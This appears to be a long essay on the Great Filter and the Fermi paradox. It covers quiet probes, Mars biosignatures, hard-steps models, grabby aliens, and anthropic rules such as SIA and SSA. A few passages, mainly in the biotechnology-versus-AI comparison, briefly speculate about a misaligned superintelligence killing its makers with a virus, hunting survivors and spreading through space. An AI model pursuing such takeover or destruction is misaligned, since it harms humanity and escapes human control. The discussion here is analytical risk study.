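The searches so far cannot rule this out. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) points out that much of the Solar System remains unsearched. It describes a project that could search images of the Moon for artefacts, using AI models that have already identified debris from human missions. Ivliev also recommends searching asteroids and stable orbits, where a small, inactive machine could last for a very long time.

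But Ivliev's argument that civilisations wouldn't all refuse to send probes also suggests that they wouldn't all stay quiet. If they differ enough that some will send probes, they probably differ enough that some will build on a large scale. Hostile AIs might differ even more. An AI that aimed to make as much of something as possible, or to compute as much as possible, would gain by using whole stars and would have no obvious reason to spare a living planet. Fear of stronger rivals might keep some AIs quiet, though an AI that believed it was the first to expand would have less to fear.

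Ivliev does not treat quiet expansion as a complete explanation. He thinks that if old civilisations had commonly reached this level, at least a few probes should be nearby, so he infers that none arose close enough to reach us. He places the filter before a civilisation has self-extending industry in space. The difficulty may lie in aligning AI, governing technology and keeping industry running beyond the home planet. This point comes later than Garrett's, because an AI could be superintelligent before it had such industry. A civilisation could still fail between the two points, but only if its superintelligence failed too.

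### Biotechnology and AI compared

The table applies the conditions for a late filter to pathogens, to AI that still depends on its makers, and to superintelligence that does not. It leaves out the condition that many species reach our stage, because that is the same for all three.

| Condition | Engineered pathogens | AI that depends on its makers | Independent superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
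| Nearly all species at our stage acquire it | Likely, because almost all want cures | Likely, especially among rivals | Plausible, though some may refuse or fail |
| It ends nearly all of them | Doubtful, because defences and levels of risk vary | Doubtful, because the period of danger may be short | Possible if almost nobody can control it |
| The end is final | Doubtful, because survivors could rebuild | Doubtful, for the same reason | Likely, because it could keep hunting survivors |
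| The end comes before visible expansion | Likely only if the yearly risk is high | Likely | Likely for the makers |
| Nothing visible remains | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, because the AI could spread |

A pathogen disappears with its victims but has trouble killing a whole species. A superintelligence could do that, but it would probably still exist afterward. The two together might seem to make a better filter than either alone.

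Whether AI and biotechnology together could be the filter depends on the kind of AI. In Garrett's example, a superintelligence kills its makers with a virus, but the AI survives and could still spread. A weaker AI is a better candidate for the filter. It could help many more people design pathogens while machines still needed people to keep them running. If one of those pathogens killed everyone, the AI would stop too and the planet would fall silent. But the pathogen would have to reach every isolated community, and this would have to happen on nearly every planet with an intelligent species before the factories there could run themselves.

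The two technologies could also cause disasters at different times. Suppose that biotechnology permanently ends 99 per cent of a million civilisations, and that the 10,000 survivors then build superintelligence, which destroys 99 per cent of them. If the AIs never expand, 100 civilisations remain, and an empty sky is still unlikely unless each has no more than about a 3 per cent chance of expanding. If the AIs do expand, nearly 10,000 of them spread through space, so the second disaster does almost nothing to explain an empty sky.

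The figure of 100 also assumes that surviving one danger does not make a civilisation better at surviving the other. Careful laboratories, trustworthy institutions and cooperative governments would help with both. If the same 1 per cent of civilisations passed both tests, 10,000 would remain instead of 100. AI could also strengthen defences against disease, so a species that learned to control its AI might survive engineered plagues much more easily.

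## Does the silent sky show that the danger lies ahead?

Biotechnology and AI each have trouble meeting all the conditions for a late filter, but some other danger might meet them. An early filter, such as an extremely improbable origin of life, would explain the silent sky just as well as a late one, so the silence alone doesn't show that such a danger exists.

### How far silence should change our minds

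Under Bayes' rule, new evidence should multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the probability of the evidence under the first divided by its probability under the second. Suppose someone gives an early filter an 80 per cent chance and a late filter 20 per cent, so the odds are 4 to 1. The sky is almost certain to be empty under either hypothesis, say with a probability of 99 per cent. The ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

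Silence does count against a third view, that there is no filter. Someone who began with 50 per cent on no filter, 40 per cent on an early one and 10 per cent on a late one should abandon the no-filter view and raise the other two to 80 and 20 per cent, doubling both. How much the silence should worry someone therefore depends on what they already believed about the origin of life and intelligence.

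Other discoveries can separate the two hypotheses. Suppose the 80 per cent probability of an early filter is split equally between the origin of life and some later step that is also in our past, such as the evolution of complex cells. Suppose also that, if life begins easily, we have a 10 per cent chance of finding traces of life that began independently on Mars. The chance of finding such traces is then 10 per cent if the filter is late and 5 per cent if it is early, so finding them would raise the probability of a late filter from 20 to 33 per cent.

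| Result of the search on Mars | Probability if the filter is late | Probability if it is early | Chance of a late filter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| no independent life | 90% | 95% | 19% |
| independent microbes | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| independent vertebrate-like animals | 1% | 0.05% | 83% |

The last row assumes that only a twentieth of the belief in an early filter rests on steps after such animals appear. All these inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values. This pattern is why Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless and would find complex fossils there more depressing than simple ones. He thought the fossil of a vertebrate-like creature would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

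The table also shows that a sterile Mars would be only slightly good news. Life might begin easily on planets like Earth and still never have begun on Mars, so failing to find it there rules out little. Martian microbes would not prove that the filter is late either, because the evolution of complex cells from simple ones could be an early filter. Bostrom points out that this step took some 1.8 billion years and, as far as anyone knows, happened only once.

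### What the rovers have found

In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a sample from Cheyava Falls, a Martian rock in an old river valley that fed a lake more than three billion years ago. The rock has pale spots with dark rims, and similar spots on Earth can come from reactions linked to microbes. In September 2025 NASA announced that the rock contained a potential biosignature, a feature that either life or ordinary chemistry might have produced. According to *НАСА обявява невероятно откритие*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud, the spots contain vivianite, an iron phosphate, and greigite, an iron sulphide. On Earth both minerals often form where microbes live in mud without oxygen.

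A 2026 study in *Science Advances* then confirmed organic carbon in two rocks from the same formation (reported in TRT Haber's *Perseverance Mars yüzeyinin hemen altında korunmuş organik karbon buldu*). The carbon atoms form large, complex networks. Such material is common on Earth, but meteorites contain it too, so it does not show that anything lived on Mars. *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026) concludes that only samples returned to Earth can settle the question.

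The Cheyava Falls sample may not reach Earth for a long time. Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026) reports that it was still on Mars in October 2026. The estimated cost of NASA's joint programme with the European Space Agency to return the samples had reached 11 billion dollars, with arrival only around 2040, and NASA's budget proposal for 2026 called for ending the programme. Even with the sample in a laboratory, scientists might struggle to tell whether microbes or chemistry alone produced its features.

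The Great Filter argument requires a second origin of life, so finding life on another planet would not be enough. Impacts can throw rock from one planet to another, and microbes might travel inside it. Hanson noted that if life began on either Earth or Mars and spread to the other, we would know little more about how easily it begins. In the example above, suppose that such a transfer had a 5 per cent chance whichever hypothesis is true, and that nobody could tell a transfer from a second origin. Finding Martian life would then raise the chance of a late filter from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent, instead of 33. If scientists could show that life on the two planets was related, the chance would stay at 20 per cent.

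It might be difficult to tell whether life on Mars began independently of life on Earth. Living Martian microbes with an unfamiliar genetic system would be strong evidence that it did, but genetic molecules would not survive for three billion years in rock.

Hanson also considered whether life is older than the Solar System and drifted here from elsewhere. Evolution could then have had perhaps ten billion more years for its improbable steps. Both planets could have life even if it is extremely hard for life to begin, although each time life began, it would also spread to many planets where the next step could happen.

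### Hard steps

The main argument that the filter is early comes from the timing of life on Earth. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) sets out his reasoning before criticising it. Evolution and the burning of the Sun seem unrelated, so it would be a coincidence if they took similar times. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically took much longer, almost no planet would produce observers in time, and the few that did would mostly produce them late. Carter preferred this explanation and concluded that beings like us are rare.

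He supposed that the delay came from one or two "hard steps", evolutionary changes that would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. Hanson illustrates such steps with an example about locks. A person has one hour to open five locks in order by guessing. The locks have one to five dials, with ten numbers on each, so guessing takes 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The person will almost always run out of time. But when all five locks do open within the hour, the average times are quite different.

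| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| time left over | – | 0.24 |

The lock with five dials is ten times as hard to open as the one with four, but when the locks are opened in time, each takes about a quarter of an hour. In general, if n hard steps must fit into a time T, the chance of completing them all is proportional to T^n. When all the steps are completed in time, each takes T/(n + 1) on average, however hard it is, and the same amount of time is left at the end.

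This undermines the common argument that life's early appearance on Earth shows that it begins easily. We could only have evolved on a planet where life started in time, so, as *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains, its early start may be an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be gathered only where observers exist. The origin of life could be like the lock with five dials.

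The rule also gives a rough way to count the hard steps. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, assume Earth has about 5.4 billion years in which complex life can evolve, of which 1.1 billion remain. If that remainder is the typical gap between steps, there have been about four hard steps. If the typical gap is the 0.4 billion years before life appeared, there have been about twelve. They use six as a cautious middle figure. The count depends heavily on how long the biosphere will last. Estimates run up to 1.9 billion more years, which would reduce the first count from four to about two.

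However, fewer steps need not mean a weaker filter. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) point out in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* that a single hard step could be improbable enough to make intelligent life extremely rare. Timing can show that a step was hard, but not how hard. Hanson gives an example with eleven steps that each reduce the odds by a factor of a hundred on average. The expected wait for a biological step is then about thirty billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. He finds such waits more plausible than the unusual physics or sociology that a different explanation would need, but they can't be measured from the fossil record.

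### A planet that had to become ready

Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. People regard these events as improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

An event can also look unique because other lineages made the same advance but died out without leaving a trace. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic organs by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know of them.

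The first lineage to succeed may also prevent others from following. Early life could have eaten or outcompeted any newer forms, and the oxygen it later produced destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

If the steps were easy, something else must have delayed humans for over four billion years, and Mills and colleagues suggest that it was mainly a lack of oxygen. For about the first 52 per cent of Earth's history, the atmosphere had at most a trace of oxygen. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of that history had passed. People cannot live permanently with much less than 53 per cent of today's oxygen, so humans appeared fairly soon after the air could support them. Carter had rejected a fast evolutionary process because he could think of no reason for such a delay.

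Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their explanation works better for the later steps than for the earlier ones. Life and photosynthesis both began without oxygen, so their timing must have other causes, such as the end of heavy meteorite bombardment or the cooling of the seas.

Replying in his blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each step might have waited for the right environment. But he thinks it would then be a remarkable coincidence that the major steps are roughly evenly spaced, with gaps similar to the time Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern.

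The spacing is weaker evidence than he suggests. He calculated earlier that the gaps between hard steps should vary widely, with a standard deviation of at least 76 per cent of the average gap. The gaps between the five candidates average 0.84 billion years and have a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion, or about 24 to 48 per cent of the average, so they are more regular than hard steps would usually produce. With so few events, the regularity could easily be chance, and biologists might choose different milestones.

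Hanson's other objection, which matters more for humanity's future, is that if life usually advances to civilisations like ours on planets like Earth, the improbable step must still be to come, unless visible expansion is impossible. Mills and colleagues do not discuss this. They mention that most scientists who search for alien signals are not surprised to have found none, because they have searched so little, but limited searching does not explain the absence of colonies.

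The filter could still be early even without hard biological steps. Mills and colleagues allow that Earth's mass, composition or orbit might be unusual. If so, oxygen might build up too slowly, or never, on most inhabited planets, and the improbable step would be forming the right planet.

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the model partly on the grounds that rare intelligence is the simplest explanation of the Fermi paradox. That inference is reasonable, but it isn't separate evidence that the filter is early, because it already relies on the silent sky.

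Telescopes may eventually provide evidence about which steps are hard. If the origin of life is a hard step, few Earth-like planets should have air that shows signs of life. If only photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is hard, many should have oxygen-free air like that of the young Earth. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common on older Earth-like planets. By Bostrom's reasoning, finding widespread oxygen would be worse news than finding microbes on Mars, because it would show that several steps that could have been an early filter are easy.

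### An empty universe without a paradox

Sandberg and colleagues defend an early filter without assuming a particular number of hard steps. They begin with an invented example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy with 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of it having none is 3.7 × 10^−44.

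Now suppose we draw each factor at random from its range, multiply the results, and repeat this many times. The average product is still one in a billion, but a few high products pull it up while many others are far lower. The galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, so the apparent paradox came from treating nine guesses as exact values.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts ranges of values, instead of single estimates, into the Drake equation to calculate the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy. Its first calculation draws values at random from published estimates of each factor. The average is 53 million civilisations, but there is a 30 per cent chance of fewer than one, which the paper treats as the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. Its second calculation uses the researchers' own judgement of the scientific uncertainty. The average is 27 million but the median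 is 0.32, with a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

Most of the uncertainty in the second calculation comes from the origin of life. The calculation uses a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude for the rate at which life begins, partly because nobody knows how large a molecule had to assemble by chance before natural selection could take over. One objection is that this range almost guarantees the result, since it gives great weight to rates so low that life would never begin. If chemists found a reliable route from simple molecules to living cells, much of the range would be ruled out. But the first calculation does not use that range, and it still gives a substantial chance that the Galaxy is empty.

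The method also shows that the silence should change our most uncertain estimates the most. When Sandberg and colleagues took the silence into account, their median estimate of the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on how much they assumed the silence rules out. Their median estimate of how long civilisations last fell by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

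This conclusion depends on their being much less certain about the past than about the future. They allowed the lifetime L to vary between 100 and ten billion years, a range of eight orders of magnitude, and the fraction of civilisations that become detectable to vary by only two. Someone who thought that a civilisation's chance of lasting might be one in 10^20 would have to revise that belief much more than they did. The conclusion would also fail if scientists reduced the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding that life began independently on Mars would reduce it considerably.

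### Grabby aliens

Hanson and his co-authors use the hard-steps rule to estimate where other civilisations are. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands quickly, visibly changes the regions it occupies, and lasts until another of its kind displaces it. They call all others "quiet".

A second puzzle is why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times as long. The chance that a planet completes n hard steps grows as T^n, where T is the time it stays habitable. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. If planets around small, long-lived stars can support life, nearly all civilisations should arise in the distant future.

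Their explanation is that grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe, and after that nobody can arise in an empty region. Anyone who sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared early, before that deadline, as we did.

The model needs only three numbers, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from something we observe:

- The number of hard steps in Earth's history, for which they use 3 to 12, indicates how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time.
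- The date of humanity's appearance indicates how often grabby civilisations arise, if we assume that our date is typical of theirs.
- The absence of visible alien regions indicates that they expand at more than half the speed of light, since we would probably see slower ones coming.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already occupy 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and our descendants might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Expanding civilisations would be common across the universe as a whole but too far apart for us to see any yet, whereas in the usual picture of a late filter almost none expand.

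The ratio R is the number of quiet civilisations for each one that becomes grabby, so a quiet civilisation's chance of becoming grabby is 1/R. The table shows roughly how high R must be before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation in various places, assuming six hard steps and an average lifetime of a million years.

| Where we might expect one other quiet civilisation | Ratio needed (R) | Chance of becoming grabby (1/R) |
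|---|---|---|
| active anywhere that we could now be seeing | over 1,000 | below 0.1% |
| in our Galaxy at any time in the past | over 10,000 | below 0.01% |
| active in our Galaxy now | over 10 million | below 0.00001% |

Anyone who hopes to detect a neighbour in the Galaxy must therefore accept that almost no civilisation at our stage expands, and presumably that ours will not either. Someone who gives humanity a one in a thousand chance of expanding should expect only about 0.1 other civilisations in the Galaxy's entire past. When one of the researchers asked people on Twitter about humanity's prospects, the median answer corresponded to an R of about 2.5.

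The model links these two beliefs but cannot show which is correct, because nothing in it determines R. The self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence, would favour larger values of R. The fraction 1/R is also not the chance of survival, because a quiet civilisation might flourish at home, and a misaligned AI that destroyed its makers and spread through space would count as grabby.

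Several assumptions are open to dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the chance of a civilisation appearing need not rise so steeply with time, and humans may not be early. Humans are also not surprisingly early if there were fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than about 50 billion years. If machines usually spread quietly, as Ivliev expects, we can infer much less from the absence of a visible frontier about how many civilisations are expanding.

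### What the searches exclude

The best evidence about large-scale engineering comes from infrared searches for waste heat. A survey of about 100,000 galaxies, which Sandberg and colleagues discuss, found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight, and only a few whose readings were consistent with more than 50 per cent. If those galaxies are typical, civilisations probably use more than 85 per cent of the starlight in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 galaxies.

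The survey could have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light, or one that surrounded only a few thousand stars. It also shows each galaxy as it was when the light left it, which was many millions of years ago for distant ones.

Searches for signals cover a much smaller region. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that present instruments could detect ordinary radio emissions like ours from about 60 light years away, and a deliberate, powerful message from 100 to 4,800 light years away. The Galaxy is much larger than this, so it could hold many civilisations like ours that nobody has detected. The table shows how much various kinds of negative evidence would change their own estimates.

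| Evidence taken into account | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| none | 52% | 38% |
| no civilisation at any of 1,000 stars examined | 53% | 39% |
| no civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| no transformed galaxy in the infrared survey | 66% | 54% |
| no interstellar settlement has reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

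The infrared survey has only a moderate effect because the analysis includes a 50 per cent chance that nobody can transform a galaxy. The absence of settlers has the largest effect, but this assumes that no machines have settled here unnoticed.

Hanson and colleagues also suggest looking for grabby civilisations that change their regions so subtly that astronomers have not yet recognised the difference. If such civilisations exist, the borders of their regions should appear as long circular arcs across the sky, and the estimate that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light would no longer hold.

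## What our own existence adds to the evidence

An empty sky barely changes the odds between an early and a late filter, but our own existence is also evidence. Some philosophers think it makes a late filter nearly certain. Others think it shows almost nothing, because anyone who asks the question must exist.

### Every observer finds life at home

Bostrom points out that every observer comes from a planet where intelligent life arose, however rare such planets are. Suppose there are 10^22 planets. If one in a thousand produces observers, 10^19 planets have them, compared with a hundred planets if only one in 10^20 does. Either way, all observers find life on their own planet. Because of this observation selection effect, Earth is not a randomly chosen planet.

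Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, express the point as a formula. If each of N planets has a chance p of producing observers, the chance that any observers exist is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is 10/N, this chance is already 99.995 per cent, so a higher p can barely raise it. On this account, our existence is evidence only against values of p so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere.

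The date when life began adds slightly more evidence. Brewer and colleagues assume that life appeared half a billion years after Earth formed. If life can begin at any time in a planet's first ten billion years, their formula makes such an early start at most about seven times as probable when life begins easily as when it almost never begins. That factor matters little because estimates of how easily life begins differ by many powers of ten.

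### Two rules and a coin toss

Philosophers who draw stronger conclusions from our existence mostly use one of two rules. An example from John Leslie and Bostrom, which Xu retells in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, shows how the two rules differ. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people and do not yet know your room number.

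Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people you might be. Tails gives a thousand people and heads gives ten, so the chance of tails is 1,000/1,010, or 99 per cent. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from the people who actually exist in some chosen class, which here is everyone God created. The size of the class makes no difference yet, so the chance of tails stays at 50 per cent.

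You then learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. Those rooms hold ten people whether the coin landed heads or tails, so under SIA the chance of tails falls to 50 per cent. Under SSA, you were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so the chance of tails falls to 1 per cent.

| Rule | Chance of tails before you know your room | Chance of tails once you know it is one of the first ten |
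|---|---|---|
| SIA | 99% | 50% |
| SSA | 50% | 1% |

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, contrasts SSA, under which you might have been a different member of the class, with SIA, under which you might not have existed at all.

### Grace's argument

In March 2010 Katja Grace applied SIA to the Great Filter in *SIA doomsday*. Suppose that an early filter and a late filter are equally likely, and that we would see no other civilisations in either case. If the filter is early, only one civilisation reaches our stage in the region we can observe. If it is late, 1,000 reach our stage and none expands. A late filter therefore gives a thousand times as many civilisations that we might be, so under SIA its probability rises from 50 per cent to 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 per cent.

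Someone who initially thought a late filter had a 20 per cent chance of being real would raise that to 99.6 per cent, and even someone who started at one in a thousand would end at about 50 per cent.

SIA alone favours any hypothesis on which civilisations like ours are common, including hypotheses on which they all expand. The argument therefore also depends on our seeing no expansion, which implies that if such civilisations are common, nearly all of them fail to expand. Xu divides the filter into two probabilities, that a star produces a civilisation at our stage and that such a civilisation then expands, and supposes that their product is one in ten billion. If the first probability is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one in ten billion and one, there is a 10 per cent chance that the second is below one in a billion. Applying SIA raises that chance to 90 per cent.

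*SIA won't doom you* raised an early objection, that Grace's model left out time. We know roughly how old the Galaxy is, and arguments about the filter depend on when civilisations appear. A later model answers much of this objection by including when we appeared.

### A universe of expanding civilisations

In that model, Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, ask how a survey of distant galaxies should change estimates of humanity's chance of survival. They make four main assumptions:

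- Civilisations at our stage appear at random places, at a rate that follows the formation of Earth-like planets after a delay of several billion years.
- A fraction q of them expand in all directions, and do not stop until they meet another expanding civilisation or the expansion of the universe puts further galaxies out of reach.
- All of them expand at about the same speed v, a fraction of the speed of light, because they all face the same practical limits.
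- No new civilisation at our stage appears in space that an expanding one already occupies.

Let γ be the rate at which civilisations at our stage appear, and let s be a constant that reflects how much space and time they have had. The share of space still empty today is e^(−γqv³s), so the number of civilisations that now find themselves at our stage under an empty sky is proportional to

γ × e^(−γqv³s)

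Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude of γ as equally likely across a very wide range. Summing over γ leaves a factor of 1/(qv³). Under SIA, they therefore divide the prior probability of each value of q by q and that of each speed by v³, then rescale so that each set of probabilities sums to 1. The date of our arrival affects only s, which cancels out.

If few civilisations expand, or if they expand slowly, more space remains for civilisations like ours. Olson and Ord imagine someone who thinks the highest practical speed of expansion is equally likely to be a tenth or nine-tenths of the speed of light. SIA makes the lower speed 729 times as likely as the higher one, which raises its probability from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

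A survey that found no expanding civilisations would partly reverse this change. If such civilisations expand slowly, they also appear at a high rate, so many should be visible. If the survey could detect a fraction f of the expanding civilisations whose light has reached us, the divisor would change from v³ to v³ + f(1 − v³).

| Share of expanding civilisations the survey could detect | Chance of the lower speed after it finds none |
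|---|---|
| none | 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| all | 50% |

Finding nothing does not change the estimate of q. Only a successful expansion by humanity would restore the original estimate, and by then it would be too late to use that estimate as a guide.

### Does a lower chance of expansion mean a lower chance of survival?

Olson and Ord split q into the separate chances of passing each challenge that all civilisations face, including survival, and show that SIA lowers the estimate of every one, so it lowers the estimated chance of survival even though a low q could also have harmless causes, such as a preference for staying at home. Suppose someone thinks a civilisation's chance of surviving is equally likely to be 90 or 10 per cent, for an average of 50 per cent. Dividing the probability of each value by the value itself, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives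 the 10 per cent value a probability of 90 per cent and lowers the average chance of survival to 18 per cent.

This applies only to hazards that leave space empty, so SIA gives no extra reason to expect a misaligned AI that spreads.

The result also assumes that intergalactic expansion is possible. Olson and Ord note that if the speed of expansion is almost certainly close to zero, our existence does not change the estimate of q. For someone who gives even a modest probability to interstellar travel being impossible, SIA should strongly favour that possibility, because it allows civilisations to be as common as possible. This filter would prevent civilisations from expanding but would not destroy them, so SIA supports the claim that almost none expand much more strongly than the claim that almost all die out.

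Olson and Ord say that progress in spaceflight will test their reasoning. If they are right, projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims to send small craft to the stars at a fifth of the speed of light, should meet unexpected difficulties. Fast craft would be evidence against SIA or part of their model, but slow craft would be only weak evidence for SIA, because many engineers expect interstellar flight to be difficult for unrelated reasons.

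Another possible test is to look for expanding civilisations. Olson calculated in an earlier paper that, under SIA, the chance of at least one being visible is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the chance is 87.5 per cent. Astronomers have noticed none, but Olson and Ord leave open how many the existing data should have revealed.

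### How many neighbours does each rule predict?

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Cook, 2022) applies both rules to one model. It extends work by Hanson, Olson and Ord, and by Lukas Finnveden, who in 2019 had used a rule about decisions. Cook's most optimistic starting assumptions give a 20 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. SIA reduces that chance to less than 0.1 per cent, while SSA raises it to 68 per cent. With two less optimistic sets of assumptions, SIA still gives less than 0.1 per cent, and SSA gives 89 and 95 per cent.

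So the choice of rule matters more than the differences between Cook's starting assumptions. Under SSA, the result also depends on whether planets around stars that outlive the Sun can support advanced life. If they certainly can, SSA favours a universe where we will eventually meet expanding civilisations.

In the simulated universe that best fits our observations, about 2.5 per cent of civilisations at our stage expand. This is far higher than the roughly three-in-a-million chance allowed by a Great Filter acting on a million neighbours. But Cook's model assumes that the fraction is at least 1 per cent, so it cannot show how far below 1 per cent SIA might lower it.

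### The doomsday argument

SSA offers a separate reason for pessimism, which does not depend on what we see in the sky. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, an article in *Synthese*, compares a history with 100 billion people and one with 100 quadrillion. Everyone in the short history is among the first 100 billion, compared with one in a million people in the long one. If the two histories seemed equally likely at first, SSA makes the short one a million times as likely as the long one.

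This is the doomsday argument, and it has the same structure as learning that your room number is 10 or less. It fails under SIA because the long history contains a million times as many people you might be, which exactly cancels the improbability of being so early.

The *Synthese* article defends SIA by showing that the alternative has strange consequences. In one of Bostrom's examples, Adam and Eve are the only people, and know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The doomsday argument implies that they are almost certainly not the first two of billions, so they should expect the deer. Bostrom accepts that Adam may reason this way, and adds that people in very unusual positions will sometimes be misled. The article replies that a sound rule should not lead Adam to expect a deer.

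Even if the doomsday argument is sound, it does not imply that humanity will end soon. Brewer and colleagues accept a mild form of it, which divides the prior probability of each possible total number of humans by that number. If every order of magnitude was equally likely beforehand, there is an even chance that the total will be at least double the number born so far. Doubling that number would take another 100 billion births, or some 770 years at about 130 million a year, which may be long enough for humanity to launch self-copying spacecraft.

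The argument does count against an enormous later population. With the same starting assumption, the chance of 100 quadrillion people or more is one in a million. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) describes a "Universal Doomsday Argument" that extends this reasoning to all species. Societies that settle many stars would be so large that most observers would belong to one, unless such societies were extremely rare. We do not belong to one, so under SSA they are probably extremely rare.

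### The first technological species, and a young one

Whitmire (2017), in *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, argues instead from Earth's history and assumes that humanity is typical of the technological species that now exist. As far as we know, we are the first such species on Earth, and we have had electronics and the power to change the planet for only about a century.

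Whitmire argues that if technological species usually died out and left their biospheres intact, others should often evolve after them. Land animals appeared about 360 million years ago, and Earth should remain habitable for people for another 1.3 billion years. Dividing the total of 1.66 billion years by 360 million gives about 4.6 opportunities for such a species to evolve. The same calculation starting from the first relatives of the primates, 60 million years ago, gives about 23.

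If the end of a technological species usually destroys the biosphere too, every such species is the first on its planet. Otherwise, Whitmire puts the chance of being first at 1/N, where N is the number of opportunities. If the two cases are equally likely at the start, the chance that the biosphere usually dies with the species becomes N/(N + 1), which is 82 per cent for 4.6 opportunities and 96 per cent for 23.

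Our youth then suggests that technological species tend to die out quickly. If typical ones are about a century old, as we are, few can be much older, and Whitmire concludes that they usually last less than about 500 years. But if one species in a thousand lasted 100 million years and the rest lasted 500 years, about 99.5 per cent of the species existing at any given time would be long-lived, and one as young as ours would be a rare exception.

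In his argument about being first, Whitmire leaves out the possibility that technological species are so improbable that few planets produce even one. In that case almost all of them would be the first on their planets, whether or not they destroyed anything. He replies that an improbable species should appear near the end of its planet's habitable period, whereas we appeared in the first 4 to 22 per cent of the time available to land animals. But if the improbable steps, such as the origin of complex cells, came before land animals, the measurement should start earlier.

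The argument about being early depends on Whitmire's definition of a technological species, which includes only biological ones. A species that handed its planet over to machine descendants after 300 years would stop counting without any catastrophe, though its civilisation could last for a billion years. Our youth may therefore show only that biological species seldom stay in charge for long.

SIA would also cancel the evidence from our civilisation's youth. Long-lived species increase the number of old civilisations but do not reduce the number of young ones, unless they prevent new ones from arising.

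### Which observers belong in the class?

SSA's answer depends on the class of observers. In the earlier example, one civilisation reaches our stage if the filter is early, and 1,000 do if it is late. If the class includes only people at our stage, SSA leaves the odds unchanged, because everyone in the class is at our stage under both hypotheses. Suppose instead that the class also includes later people, and that the single civilisation expands and produces a million times as many of them as there are people at our stage. The chance of being at our stage is then one in a million if the filter is early and 100% if it is late, so SSA strongly favours the late filter.

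*Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's summary of her thesis, explains that SSA favours large filters between our stage and later stages in the reference class. If the class includes earlier creatures, SSA also favours smaller filters between their stages and ours. The thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, tested SIA, SSA and a third rule based on how likely it is that anyone would have exactly your experiences. SIA and the third rule reliably raised the estimated risk of extinction, while the result under SSA depended on the details.

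Whitmire rejects the doomsday argument because its reference class includes people who do not exist yet. Nobody can draw at random from future humans, he says, just as the Allies in the Second World War could not use the serial numbers of captured German tanks to estimate how many tanks Germany would ever build. His own argument uses only species that exist now.

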